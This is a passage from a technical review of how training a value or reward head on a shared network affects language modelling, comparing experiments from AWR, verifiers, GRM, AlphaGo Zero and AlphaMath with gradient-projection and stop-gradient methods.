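The largest difference, 1.6 points in favour of the shared model on ALFWorld at 1.5 billion parameters, slightly exceeds the standard deviation of either method. Each of the other five differences is smaller than the standard deviation of at least one method. WebShop also has a partial-credit score, on which the shared model was 2.6 points lower at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.7 higher at 7 billion and 2.4 lower at 14 billion. The larger models complete nearly every ALFWorld task with either method, which leaves little room for a difference.

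The comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing, because ordinary PPO has no *Q* loss. Liang and colleagues also trained the shared model without this loss, which makes it a closer match to PPO. On ALFWorld, this version completed 92.2% of tasks at 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 93.0% for the separate critic. At 7 billion, the figures were 91.2% and 95.8%. Sharing may therefore have harmed the larger model, with the *Q* loss making up for the harm. Three seeds are too few to be confident about this, and the two methods may have differed in other details, such as how they normalised the advantages.

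Another ablation gives stronger evidence that the value loss can do harm. A completed task earned a reward of 10, but the team divided the value targets by 10 before training on them. When they removed this scaling, success on ALFWorld fell from 94.6% to 80.5% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 96.1% to 85.7% at 7 billion. The smaller model's largest drop was on chores that involve two objects, from 87.7% to 45.2%.

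Without the scaling, the targets are ten times as large, so the gradient entering the trunk can eventually be a hundred times as large. A loss weight of 0.1 can then act like a weight of 10. Liang and colleagues suggest a more specific cause: large value predictions require large logit differences, which disturb the structure of the pretrained logits.

Poor value predictions could also explain some of the drop. The value loss limits how far a prediction can usefully move in each round of training. The unscaled predictions had ten times as far to move, so if the team kept the same limit, the policy would have received inaccurate advantages until the predictions neared their targets. Two further runs would help identify the cause. One would use unscaled targets with a loss weight a hundred times smaller, and the other would apply the unscaled loss to a separate critic. If the policy did just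 as badly with the separate critic, interference in the trunk would not be the reason.

Even without scaling, the shared model outperformed GRPO, which has no critic and reached 72.8% and 77.6% on ALFWorld at the two sizes. Agents trained with a value loss that was far too strong still performed better than agents trained without value predictions, at least with the settings used here.

Gentler training may explain why the result was milder than in 2020. Liang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, one-fifteenth of what Stiennon and colleagues used for a model of similar size. They also kept the value loss small and ran only 150 optimisation steps. But task success is a coarse measure of language quality, because an agent can complete a chore with clumsy or repetitive reasoning. Liang and colleagues did not measure perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss) or ask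 people to judge the text.

### A value head during pretraining

Korbak and colleagues called their pretraining method with a value head advantage-weighted regression (AWR). Written as a loss to minimise, it is

$$L_{\text{AWR}} = -\alpha\sum_t e^{A_t/\beta}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_t (v_t-R_t)^2$$

where $R_t$ is the score of the sentence or line that contains token *t*, and the advantage $A_t$ is $R_t - v_t$. The constant α divides the weight between the two losses. Dividing the whole expression by α shows that the value loss has a relative weight of λ = (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.5, the two terms count equally, and with α = 0.05, the value loss counts 19 times as much.

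Reward-weighted regression (RWR) has no value head. It multiplies the language-modelling loss for each sentence or line by $e^{R/\beta}$, so it gives less weight to text with a low score. Plain pretraining weights all text equally.

The team tested what the models had learned by fine-tuning them on eight classification tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. This mainly tests whether the trunk contains useful features, not how well the model writes. The table shows the average scores and settings for models pretrained to avoid toxic language or personal information.

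| Pretraining method | Task | GLUE average | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Toxicity | 72.1 | 64 | 0.0005 |
| AWR, with value head | Toxicity | 66.0 | 1,024 | 0.001 |
| RWR, no value head | Toxicity | 58.2 | 1,024 | 0.0005 |
| Plain | Personal information | 72.1 | 64 | 0.0005 |
| AWR, with value head | Personal information | 72.7 | 64 | 0.0005 |
| RWR, no value head | Personal information | 70.1 | 64 | 0.0005 |

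A network with no pretraining scored 53.4 after the same kind of fine-tuning. On the toxicity task, AWR therefore lost about a third of the benefit of pretraining, and RWR lost about three quarters. Both methods reweight the text, but only AWR has a value head, and AWR did better than RWR on both tasks. The main cause of the harm is therefore probably the reweighting rather than the value head.

The training settings make this conclusion doubtful. All the models saw the same number of tokens, so a batch 16 times as large meant one-sixteenth as many updates. On the toxicity task, AWR and RWR both used the larger batch and plain training did not. AWR also had twice RWR's learning rate, which may have partly compensated for having fewer updates. These differences alone could produce the order in the table.

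The reweighting was probably mild. In the toxicity task, the reward was minus the estimated probability that a sentence was toxic, and β was 1, so RWR's weights ranged only from 0.37 for a certainly toxic sentence to 1 for a harmless one. Text generated by the plainly trained model had an average toxicity of 0.0141, and a sentence with that score would get a weight of 0.986. If the training text was similarly toxic, RWR was close to plain training with far fewer updates, and the fewer updates seem a likelier reason for the 14-point drop than the reweighting. Korbak and colleagues chose the batch sizes by training loss, so large batches may have suited these methods better than small ones. A run of plain training with a batch size of 1,024 would show how much of the drop came from batch size alone.

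The personal-information task allows a cleaner comparison because all three methods used the same batch size and learning rate. AWR gave the value loss as much weight as the text loss and still scored slightly higher than plain training. RWR's average was 2 points lower, but its score varied by 2.3 points between repeats of the fine-tuning. Those repeats started from the same pretrained model, so they do not measure variation from pretraining.

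The value loss was probably too weak in this task to do much harm. The reward was minus the number of pieces of personal information per character, so a 100-character sentence with one name would have a reward of −0.01. If the value head predicted 0, its squared error would be 0.0001, while the next-token loss of a small model is typically around 3. With α = 0.5, the two losses had equal weights, but the value loss probably produced much smaller gradients in the trunk. The result shows that adding a value head need not harm the trunk's features, but it is little evidence about the effect of a value loss with larger rewards.

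Korbak and colleagues also tested text output directly, with worse results. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, AWR and RWR were both less accurate than plain training, especially after the toxicity task. Their probabilities also tended to be further from those of GPT-3, a much larger model used as a reference for general ability. Their samples were about as varied as those from plain training but slightly more repetitive. Good GLUE scores therefore do not rule out damage to next-word prediction, because fine-tuning can repair or bypass some of it. But RWR had the same problems without a value head, so these tests do not show that the value loss caused them.

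In a third task, the models learned to write Python code that follows a style guide. AWR used α = 0.05, so the value loss had 19 times the weight of the text loss. Models trained with AWR and RWR both solved fewer problems on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, than the model trained with plain training. AWR made only a quarter as many updates as the other two methods, so it is again impossible to tell how much the value head contributed.

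## Cases where training both losses together helps

Several teams have found that reward models and verifiers score responses more accurately when they also train on a language-modelling loss. Most of the experiments did not measure whether the value loss helped or harmed the model's writing.

### Verifiers for maths problems

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to check solutions to school maths problems. Their dataset, GSM8K, has 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They trained one model, the generator, on human-written solutions for two epochs (passes through the data). They then used it to generate 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which solutions reached the right answer. At test time, the generator produced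 100 solutions to each problem and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With 6 billion parameters in each model, the system slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that generated one solution per problem.

The verifier is a language model with a scalar output at every token. Its value head has only two parameters of its own, a gain *g* and a bias *b*, which rescale the logit of one reserved vocabulary entry *s*:

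$$v_t = g\,(W_s\cdot h_t) + b$$

Half of the verifier's training data was the generator's solutions, and the verifier was trained to predict whether each was correct, with a squared-error loss. The other half was the human-written solutions, with the ordinary next-token loss. The team added the two losses without weights. They called adding the language-modelling loss "a strict improvement" over training on correctness alone, but published only a graph of the result.

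Their explanation is that a model that better understands how solutions are written can more easily tell good ones from bad. In line with this, a verifier started from the generator's weights did slightly better than one started from the original pretrained model.

The text loss may also have reduced overfitting. Verifiers that scored only the finished solution soon overfitted, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, largely prevented this. The comparison of joint and correctness-only training used no dropout, so the text loss might help less when dropout is already limiting overfitting. The joint run also processed twice as much data.

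Despite this result, Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator separate from the verifier to prevent it from overfitting, although they thought it should be possible in principle to combine the two models. When they trained a generator for up to 100 epochs, the accuracy of its single best guess kept improving. But the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right peaked within the first few epochs and then fell, because the model became overconfident and its solutions less varied. They therefore trained the generator for only two epochs. The verifier's training data repeated every human-written solution 100 times, so the verifier would probably have been poor at generating varied solutions.

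Repetition, not the value gradient, would have caused that damage. Ziegler and colleagues' merged policy and reward model failed for a similar reason, although in that case the reward model had too little data.

### An extra training stage for preference models

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They wanted reward models that could learn from few human comparisons, so they added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. It used millions of pairs of texts from public websites, such as two answers to the same Stack Exchange question with different numbers of votes. A value head scored each text at its last token, and the model trained on the pairwise loss. They could also add an equally weighted next-token loss on the better text of each pair.

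They tried each loss alone and both together, and then fine-tuned every model in the same way, using both losses.

| Losses in the extra stage | Accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with no extra stage |
|---|---|
| Pairwise loss only | Better with few fine-tuning examples, worse with more |
| Language-modelling loss only | About the same |
| Both | Consistently better |

The published curves are for an extra training stage on Reddit comments, followed by fine-tuning on comparisons of summaries or on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. The team reports the same pattern for its other datasets. The run with only the language-modelling loss, a control that the verifier experiment lacked, rules out that the models merely benefited from more training on text.

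Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the pairwise loss alone learns shortcuts, such as text length or the frequency of certain words. These shortcuts predict votes on one website but fail elsewhere. A model that also has to predict every word must keep richer features, which the value head can then use.

Another of their experiments indirectly supports this account. It ranked answers by the probability a language model gave each one, without using a value head. This worked about as well as a preference model for checking whether code was correct, but much worse for summaries and HellaSwag, the two tasks in the published curves. The text loss therefore probably helped by preserving information from which the value head could learn a ranking, rather than by supplying a ready-made one.

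The comparison measured how well the models picked the better response. It did not test their writing.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, added a frozen base model to the comparison. Their concern was that a randomly initialised value head can distort the pretrained features, so that the model fits its training comparisons but misjudges unfamiliar ones. Their generalizable reward model (GRM) keeps the language-modelling head and minimises

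$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

Here $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual pairwise loss, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a text loss on the preferred response *y*⁺ to the prompt *x*. The default version is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log p(y^{+}\mid x)\big)$$

with α = 0.01 and β = 0.1. This looks unlike cross-entropy but behaves much like it. Its gradient is the gradient of −log *p* multiplied by β(1 − σ(β log *p*)). A whole response usually has a tiny probability. If log *p* is −100, σ(−10) is about 0.00005, and the multiplier is almost exactly β. For all but very short responses, the loss is therefore ordinary cross-entropy with a tenth of the weight. The team's own results fit this: ordinary cross-entropy with α = 0.001 gave nearly the same accuracy as the default.

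A weight of 0.001 also has more effect than its size suggests, because the formula uses the probability of the whole response and so sums the loss over tokens instead of averaging it. For a 200-token response, 0.001 times the sum equals 0.2 times the average.

Yang and colleagues derive the text loss from an imagined opponent, a policy that earns as much reward as it can from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting from an original model ρ. They train the reward model to keep this opponent's best result low. The best opponent is the optimal policy $\pi_{\text{best}}$ that appeared in the discussion of Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment test. If *Z* is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one, the reward can be written as

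$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

and the opponent's penalised reward comes to β log *Z*. Now shift the scores so that the preferred responses have an average reward of zero. Averaging the equation over those responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log Z(x)\big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{best}}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\rho(y^{+}\mid x)}\right]$$

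Since ρ is fixed, weakening the opponent means making the preferred responses more probable under $\pi_{\text{best}}$, and a next-token loss on those responses does this. But in the derivation the reward model fully determines $\pi_{\text{best}}$, while GRM replaces $\pi_{\text{best}}$ with a language-modelling head with its own weights. The derivation therefore only motivates the loss, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

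The main experiments used gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model, trained on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The frozen arm trained only a value head. The other two arms also trained the trunk, through low-rank adapters. Plain fine-tuning used the pairwise loss alone, and GRM added the text loss. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each model judged correctly. The first test set also comes from Unified-Feedback, while HHH-Alignment (on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench come from elsewhere.

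| Training comparisons | Method | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Frozen base | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Plain fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Frozen base | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Plain fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 8,000 | Frozen base | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
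| 8,000 | Plain fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

With 400,000 comparisons, training the trunk clearly beat freezing it, so the pretrained features alone were not enough. Adding the text loss gained another 1.1 points on familiar data and 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment. With 8,000 comparisons, plain fine-tuning did worse than the frozen base on HHH-Alignment, as expected if fine-tuning had distorted the pretrained features.

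That last result is uncertain, though, because Askell and colleagues wrote only about 200 comparisons for HHH-Alignment. The standard error of a score near 75% is therefore about 3 points, and the gap between the frozen base and plain fine-tuning was 3.7. The advantage of the text loss is more convincing because it appears on all three tests at all three sizes.

Plain fine-tuning also used a different value head, a linear one, while the other two arms used a small two-layer network. The team tested GRM with a linear head on the RewardBench benchmark, and the advantage remained. With 400,000 comparisons, average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 71.5% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 76.3% to 79.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. With 40,000, it rose from 64.5% to 69.5% for the smaller model and from 68.2% to 78.3% for the larger one.

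The larger gains with less data suggest that the text loss works mainly by preventing overfitting. A comparison indicates only which of two responses was better, but the preferred response supplies a next-token target at every position. The text does not have to be a good answer to help. When the team replaced the preferred responses with general text from websites, books and scientific papers, accuracy with 400,000 comparisons was about the same (73.0%, 79.2% and 74.3% on the three tests). With 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 4.2 points lower with general text than with preferred responses, but 4.2 points higher than with no text loss.

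Raising α, the weight on the text loss, to 0.1 lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar tests compared with smaller values, so the text loss can also interfere with value prediction.

The low-rank adapters are another limitation, because they limit how much either loss can change the trunk. In a separate run, the team trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an existing reward model with the same base and training data. The text loss therefore seems to help without adapters too.

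Yang and colleagues used their reward models to train a separate gemma-2B-it policy with PPO, with no penalty for drift. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies' outputs on 100 prompts and preferred the policy trained with GRM on 68 and the one trained with the plain reward model on 27. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the figures were 73 and 21. A more reliable reward model evidently trains a better policy. Because a separate network wrote the text being judged, the comparison does not measure the quality of the text that GRM's own language-modelling head would produce after training on the pairwise loss.

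### A shared network for playing Go

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is not a language model, but its developers measured both outputs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it one network that takes in the board and produces a probability *p* for every move and a value *v* that predicts the winner. Its loss is

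$$L = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a\log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The outcome *z* is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the last term discourages large weights. The targets π come from a tree search, which looks ahead from each position and usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The move loss is cross-entropy towards these given targets, so it is more like a language-modelling loss than a policy loss, even though the program generates its own games.

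Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games to measure the effect of sharing. They combined two designs, an older convolutional one and a newer residual one, with either separate or shared networks for moves and values. Sharing slightly lowered the accuracy of move prediction, but it reduced the error in predicting winners and raised playing strength by about 600 points on the Elo rating scale, a lead that corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Switching to the residual design raised playing strength by a similar amount.

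The paper attributes the gain partly to efficiency but mainly to regularisation, because both objectives push the network towards features that serve several purposes. DeepMind (2017) mentions only efficiency in its announcement of the program. The match results cannot separate the two causes, because every player had five seconds per move and a single network can evaluate more positions in that time than two networks can. Games in which each player evaluated the same number of positions would have isolated the effect on quality. The lower value error does suggest better features, since it does not depend on thinking time.

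The drop in move accuracy might be a small case of interference, but the measure is doubtful. It counts how often the network's top choice matches a human professional's move. A network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games scored higher on this measure than the self-taught one but played much worse.

Even a real loss of move quality might not matter much in Go, because the search can use better value estimates to reject weak moves. A chatbot normally samples directly from its language-modelling head without such a search, so readers would see any decline in that output.

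### Tree search with a language model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, applied a similar design to maths problems. They added a linear value head to DeepSeekMath-Base, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and used a tanh function to keep its output between −1 and 1. The model needed only 15,000 questions and their final answers. In each of three rounds, a tree search produced correct and incorrect solutions, along with an estimate $\tilde V$ of how promising each step was. The model then trained on

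$$L = -\log p(x^{+}\mid q) + \beta\left[\sum_{t\in x^{+}}(V_t-\tilde V_t)^2 + \sum_{t\in x^{-}}(V_t-\tilde V_t)^2\right]$$

where *q* is the question and *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ are a correct and an incorrect solution. The text output learns only from correct solutions, through a language-modelling loss, while the value head learns from both. The value weight β was small, though the paper is inconsistent about it and gives both 0.01 and 0.1. For a Llama 3 model it was only 0.0005.

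The next table gives the percentage of problems solved. MATH consists of competition problems and is harder than GSM8K. In the last two rows, the model generates five next steps for each partial solution it has kept, and the value head selects which to continue.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, two examples in the prompt | 59.7 | 33.2 |
| After training, text output alone | 73.5 | 53.6 |
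| After training, search keeps one partial solution | 81.1 | 62.8 |
| After training, search keeps three | 84.1 | 66.3 |

In the second row, the text output improved by 20 points on MATH while sharing its trunk with a value head, so any harm from interference was small compared with the benefit of the new solutions. However, Chen and colleagues did not train a model on the same solutions without the value loss. That model's text output alone might have reached 52% or 56%, so the experiment does not show whether the value loss helped or hurt.

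The value head also accounts for only part of the gain from search. When the trained model wrote five full solutions and took a majority vote on the answer, it solved 61.8% of MATH problems, only one percentage point less than the search that kept a single partial solution. The value head made a clearer difference when the search kept three partial solutions. That version chose from up to 15 candidate steps at a time but took less time per problem than the vote (2.3 seconds instead of 2.9).

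### Models that both write and judge

Since 2025, some developers have again tried to merge the policy and the reward model completely. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements in both writing and judging from a single model, but the model writes its judgements as text, so it has no value loss that could interfere with language modelling.

*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a scalar output. Its model takes an image and an instruction, and a shared trunk feeds a value head and a language head. The value head is trained on preference rankings and treats each score as a normal distribution instead of a single number, to allow for inconsistent human ratings. The language head learns to write critiques from 200,000 examples, for which GPT-5 wrote critiques to agree with each example's score. The text loss has a weight of 0.7.

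This model learns to write critiques, which give reasons for the score, whereas GRM learns from preferred responses, which are examples of good writing. Learning to predict critiques should therefore push the trunk towards features that the value head needs, and the two gradients may conflict less often. But the model is trained to explain its scores, so even excellent critiques would not show that a model can keep its general writing ability while it learns to score.

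For a policy loss, the closest to a positive result is an ablation by Liang and colleagues, in which agents trained without the *Q* loss completed fewer household tasks. This extra value loss may have improved the trunk's features or made the remaining value predictions, and therefore the advantages, more accurate.

To test directly how a value loss affects language modelling, one would train two models on the same text, one with the value loss and one without, and compare their writing. Hydra-SFT, which trains a text output and a reward output together, comes close to this. The combination did no harm at 7 billion parameters but did some at 1.3 billion.

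## Changing the update: loss weights, gradient projection, blocked gradients and separate phases

Developers who want to keep a single network can shrink the value gradient before it reaches the trunk, change its direction, block it, or let it through only at certain times. These changes affect only training, so they don't slow the finished model.

### Loss weights

The simplest change is to lower λ, the weight on the value loss, which can correct an imbalance of scale. For example, Liang and colleagues trained on unscaled rewards of up to 10, and a much smaller λ might have prevented some of the damage.

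With an Adam-type optimiser, lowering the value-loss weight λ need not slow the value head's learning. Only the value loss trains the head's weights, and shrinking all their gradients by the same factor barely changes their updates. In the trunk, where the value and text gradients are combined, a lower λ reduces the value loss's influence. It also reduces the head's contribution to the total gradient norm, so clipping shrinks the text gradient less.

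However, λ cannot change the angle between the gradients. In the two-weight example, with $g_T = (1, 0)$ and $g_V = (-3, 4)$, a λ between 0.12 and 1/3 lowers both losses, but the text loss falls more slowly than it would with λ = 0. A constant λ also cannot adjust to a value gradient that grows as the head learns.

Setting the value-loss weight λ too low does not harm the model's text when the other loss is next-token prediction on fixed text. With a policy loss it can, because a poorly trained critic produces inaccurate advantage estimates. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an inaccurate critic can destabilise training if the actor's loss dominates, while the shared features suit value prediction but not policy improvement if the critic's loss dominates.

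Cobbe and colleagues also point out that a shared network practically forces both losses to use the same data the same number of times, whatever the value of λ. On the Procgen games, PPO worked best with three passes over each batch. When they separated the two losses, a single pass was nearly always enough for the policy, so the extra passes had probably helped only the value function. They had tried many values of λ for their PPO baseline and used a nearly optimal one, but PPO still learned more slowly than their phased method in almost every game.

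### Projecting out the conflict

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced a method that changes the gradients' directions, called projecting conflicting gradients (PCGrad). At each step it computes the two gradients separately and takes their dot product. If the result is zero or positive, both gradients stay as they are. If it is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

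$$g_T' = g_T - \frac{g_T\cdot g_V}{|g_V|^2}\,g_V, \qquad g_V' = g_V - \frac{g_T\cdot g_V}{|g_T|^2}\,g_T$$

Both formulas use the original gradients, and the optimiser receives the sum of the results. In the two-weight example the dot product is −3, which gives

$$g_T' = (1,0) + \tfrac{3}{25}(-3,4) = (0.64,\,0.48), \qquad g_V' = (-3,4) + 3\,(1,0) = (0,\,4)$$

The projected gradients sum to (0.64, 4.48). To first order, a step of size η against this sum lowers the text loss by 0.64η and the value loss by 16η, whereas the same step against the sum of the original gradients would raise the text loss by 2η. In general, each loss falls at 1 − *c*² times the rate it would fall alone (64% here), where *c* is the cosine between the original gradients.

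A weighted sum can produce exactly the same step:

$$(0.64,\,4.48) = 4\,g_T + 1.12\,g_V = 4\,(g_T + 0.28\,g_V)$$

This is ordinary joint training with λ = 0.28 and a learning rate four times as large. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved that PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting the losses at every step. When two gradients conflict, the equivalent λ lies inside the range where both losses fall, unless the gradients are exactly opposite. In that case PCGrad reduces both to zero and the trunk stops learning, though Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely with noisy batches.

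Projection does not fix a difference in scale. In the example, it keeps all of (0, 4), the part of the value gradient at right angles to the text gradient. A long step in that direction can still raise the text loss if that loss is curved. Two variants offer more protection. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes the part of the user's task gradient that opposes a safety gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. A developer could protect a text gradient from a value gradient in the same way. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) also caps the altered gradient's length at that of the main gradient.

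The table shows these methods applied to the example with λ = 1. For the last column, we assume that the text loss has a curvature of 2 in the second weight and that η = 0.1.

| Method | Combined gradient | Text loss, first order | Value loss, first order | Text loss with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 4) | +2.0η | −22η | +0.36 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 4.48) | −0.64η | −16η | +0.14 |
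| Projecting the value gradient only | (1, 4) | −1.0η | −13η | +0.06 |
| The same with a length limit | (1, 1) | −1.0η | −1.0η | −0.09 |
| Text gradient only | (1, 0) | −1.0η | +3.0η | −0.10 |

Only the length limit lowers the text loss while still improving the value loss, though the value loss improves very slowly. A smaller λ would also help. With λ = 0.3, the plain sum raises the curved text loss by about 0.004, while PCGrad lowers it by about 0.036.

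The theory behind PCGrad is limited. Yu and colleagues showed that one projected step lowers the total loss at least as much as a plain step if the gradients conflict strongly and differ greatly in length, the curvature is high, and the learning rate is large enough. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks. Two is enough for a text loss and a value loss, but the guarantee also requires convex losses, which neural networks do not have.

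Noise is probably a bigger practical problem. At the noise levels Aitchison and Sweetser report for Atari, a true cosine of −0.6 would be measured as about −0.11. PCGrad would then remove from each gradient a component only 11% as long as that gradient, and most of the real conflict would remain.

Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad improved reinforcement learning on several robot tasks at once by more than 30 percentage points. Kurin and colleagues later compared PCGrad and similar methods with a plain sum of the losses on three image datasets and on sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. No method consistently beat the plain sum once they had added standard regularisation and normalised the rewards. They suspect that the earlier baseline did badly because its rewards were not normalised. They attribute PCGrad's apparent benefits to reduced overfitting, which dropout or early stopping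 can achieve with less computation.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested transformers that translate English into two other languages, with a next-token loss for each. They trained models with fixed weights, giving French anywhere from 10% to 90% of the examples, and plotted the best trade-offs between the languages. For French with Chinese or German, PCGrad and four other methods only matched points on this curve. PCGrad's implicit weights hardly changed during most training runs, which explains why fixed weights could replace them. For French with Romanian, which had far less data, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave better test results than any specialised method.

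Both teams also measured how much computing a separate gradient for each loss slows training. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, speed fell from about 12 steps per second to 5. Making the model four times as deep slowed training by a similar amount and improved translation for both languages. Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad 35 times slower than summing the losses on a dataset with 40 tasks, but only 30% slower on one with far fewer. A language model with a value head has two losses, so the extra time would be moderate, but the system would also have to store a second gradient for the whole trunk.

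Despite these results, recomputing λ at every step could work better than keeping it constant when a text loss is paired with a value loss. Two translation losses have the same units and behave similarly throughout training, but a new value head sends almost no gradient into the trunk at first and much more later, so the best λ may change over time.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on a language model. The closest work applies projection to several policy losses. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) projects the gradients of different reasoning tasks separately within each module of the network. *MCPDisCo* (2026) trains agents that use tools, projecting the gradients from a reasoning reward and an action reward, and cautions that projection does not guarantee steady improvement. *DORA* (2026), which speeds up image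 models by discarding some of their input, uses PCGrad between two policies that share an encoder but does not apply it to the critic's updates.

### Blocking the value gradient

With a stop-gradient, only the text loss trains the trunk, while the value loss trains the head at full strength. Unlike a frozen trunk, this one keeps changing, so the head has to keep adjusting to new features.

*Short-to-Long* (2026) analyses a small model in which several value heads share a feature. Each head's loss adds a term to a constant *K*, and the shared feature settles only if the learning rate times *K* stays below 2. Heads that predict rewards further into the future add larger terms. Blocking a head's gradient removes its term from *K*, so the other losses train the feature as if that head did not exist.

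The most direct comparison on transformers is in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Kachaev, Zelezetsky et al., 2025), which trained small GPT-2-like models to control simulated robots. It compared separate trunks for the actor and critic, a shared trunk trained by both losses, and a shared trunk trained only by the actor's loss, with the critic's gradients blocked. Separate trunks and the blocked shared trunk performed similarly. When both losses trained the shared trunk, performance collapsed, and on one task the gradients became extremely large. The paper's list of configurations swaps the descriptions of the two shared designs, but the blocked version is the stable one in its figures, discussion and recommendation.

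Kachaev and colleagues attribute the collapse to conflicting gradients. Growing gradient lengths show instability, but they don't show that the gradients pointed in opposite directions. The algorithm they used, TD3, also trains the critic partly on its own predictions for the next time step, so a change in the shared features can alter both the prediction and its target. This feedback is weaker when a value head learns from the observed reward of a finished response. The models also started from random weights, so they had no language ability to lose.

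*ADAPT* uses a stop-gradient in a much larger model. It trains the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts text, images and sound, to steer a robot through dark factories. The value head reads the hidden state just before the model chooses an action. The team blocked the value head's gradient because they expected interference to be worst while the head was still learning the scale of the returns. They also trained the head alone for up to 100 updates before PPO, stopping sooner if it explained more than half the variance in the returns three times in a row. During PPO, the head's learning rate was 100 times that of the language model's adapters.

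Because the value head's gradient is blocked, its loss cannot train the trunk to supply missing information, so the team gave the head the remaining fraction of the action budget as a direct input. The head needs this because the same sounds and obstacles can occur at the start of an attempt or just before time runs out, when much less reward is available. In the noisiest test condition, PPO raised the success rate from 62.9% to 67.4% on familiar factory layouts. The blocked critic was evidently good enough to train a better policy, but the main ablations varied the audio adapter, the reward and the action history, so they do not show what the stop-gradient contributed.

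Blocking the gradient also lets the value head reuse data without causing the trunk to overfit. In *How Much, Then Where*, the head trains on targets from the latest ten steps of policy training, with about 850 new targets per step. Blocking the gradient might also have eased the problem Ziegler and colleagues had when they repeated a small set of human comparisons in a merged network, but their value output would then have depended entirely on features that the policy loss happened to produce.

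If the layers above and below a stop-gradient share weights, a loss applied above it can still change weights used below it. *Rethinking Local Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) places a stop-gradient halfway up a language model. The text loss trains the upper half, and a separate loss trains the lower half to preserve information about the input. With weight tying, the text loss could still change the input embedding table at the bottom of the network, so the paper keeps that table and the output matrix as separate weights. An ordinary value head avoids this problem because it has its own weights, but the loss on a value computed from vocabulary logits can change rows of a tied matrix even if the gradient to the hidden state is blocked. If those rows belong to reserved tokens that never appear in text, the damage should be small.

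Their results also suggest a compromise: letting the value loss train only the upper layers. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 69.7% to 46.6%, but it was 72.1% when the loss trained only the upper layers. This experiment used a next-token prediction loss, so it is unknown whether a value loss would do similar damage to the lower layers.

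### What the trunk no longer learns

A stop-gradient prevents the value loss from training the trunk. Cobbe and colleagues found that this training mattered on Procgen, where PPO needed a shared network so that the policy could use features learned from the value loss. That result is hard to reconcile with Garcin and colleagues' finding that separate networks did better than a shared one on the same games. The benefit of value gradients may therefore depend on details of the training setup.

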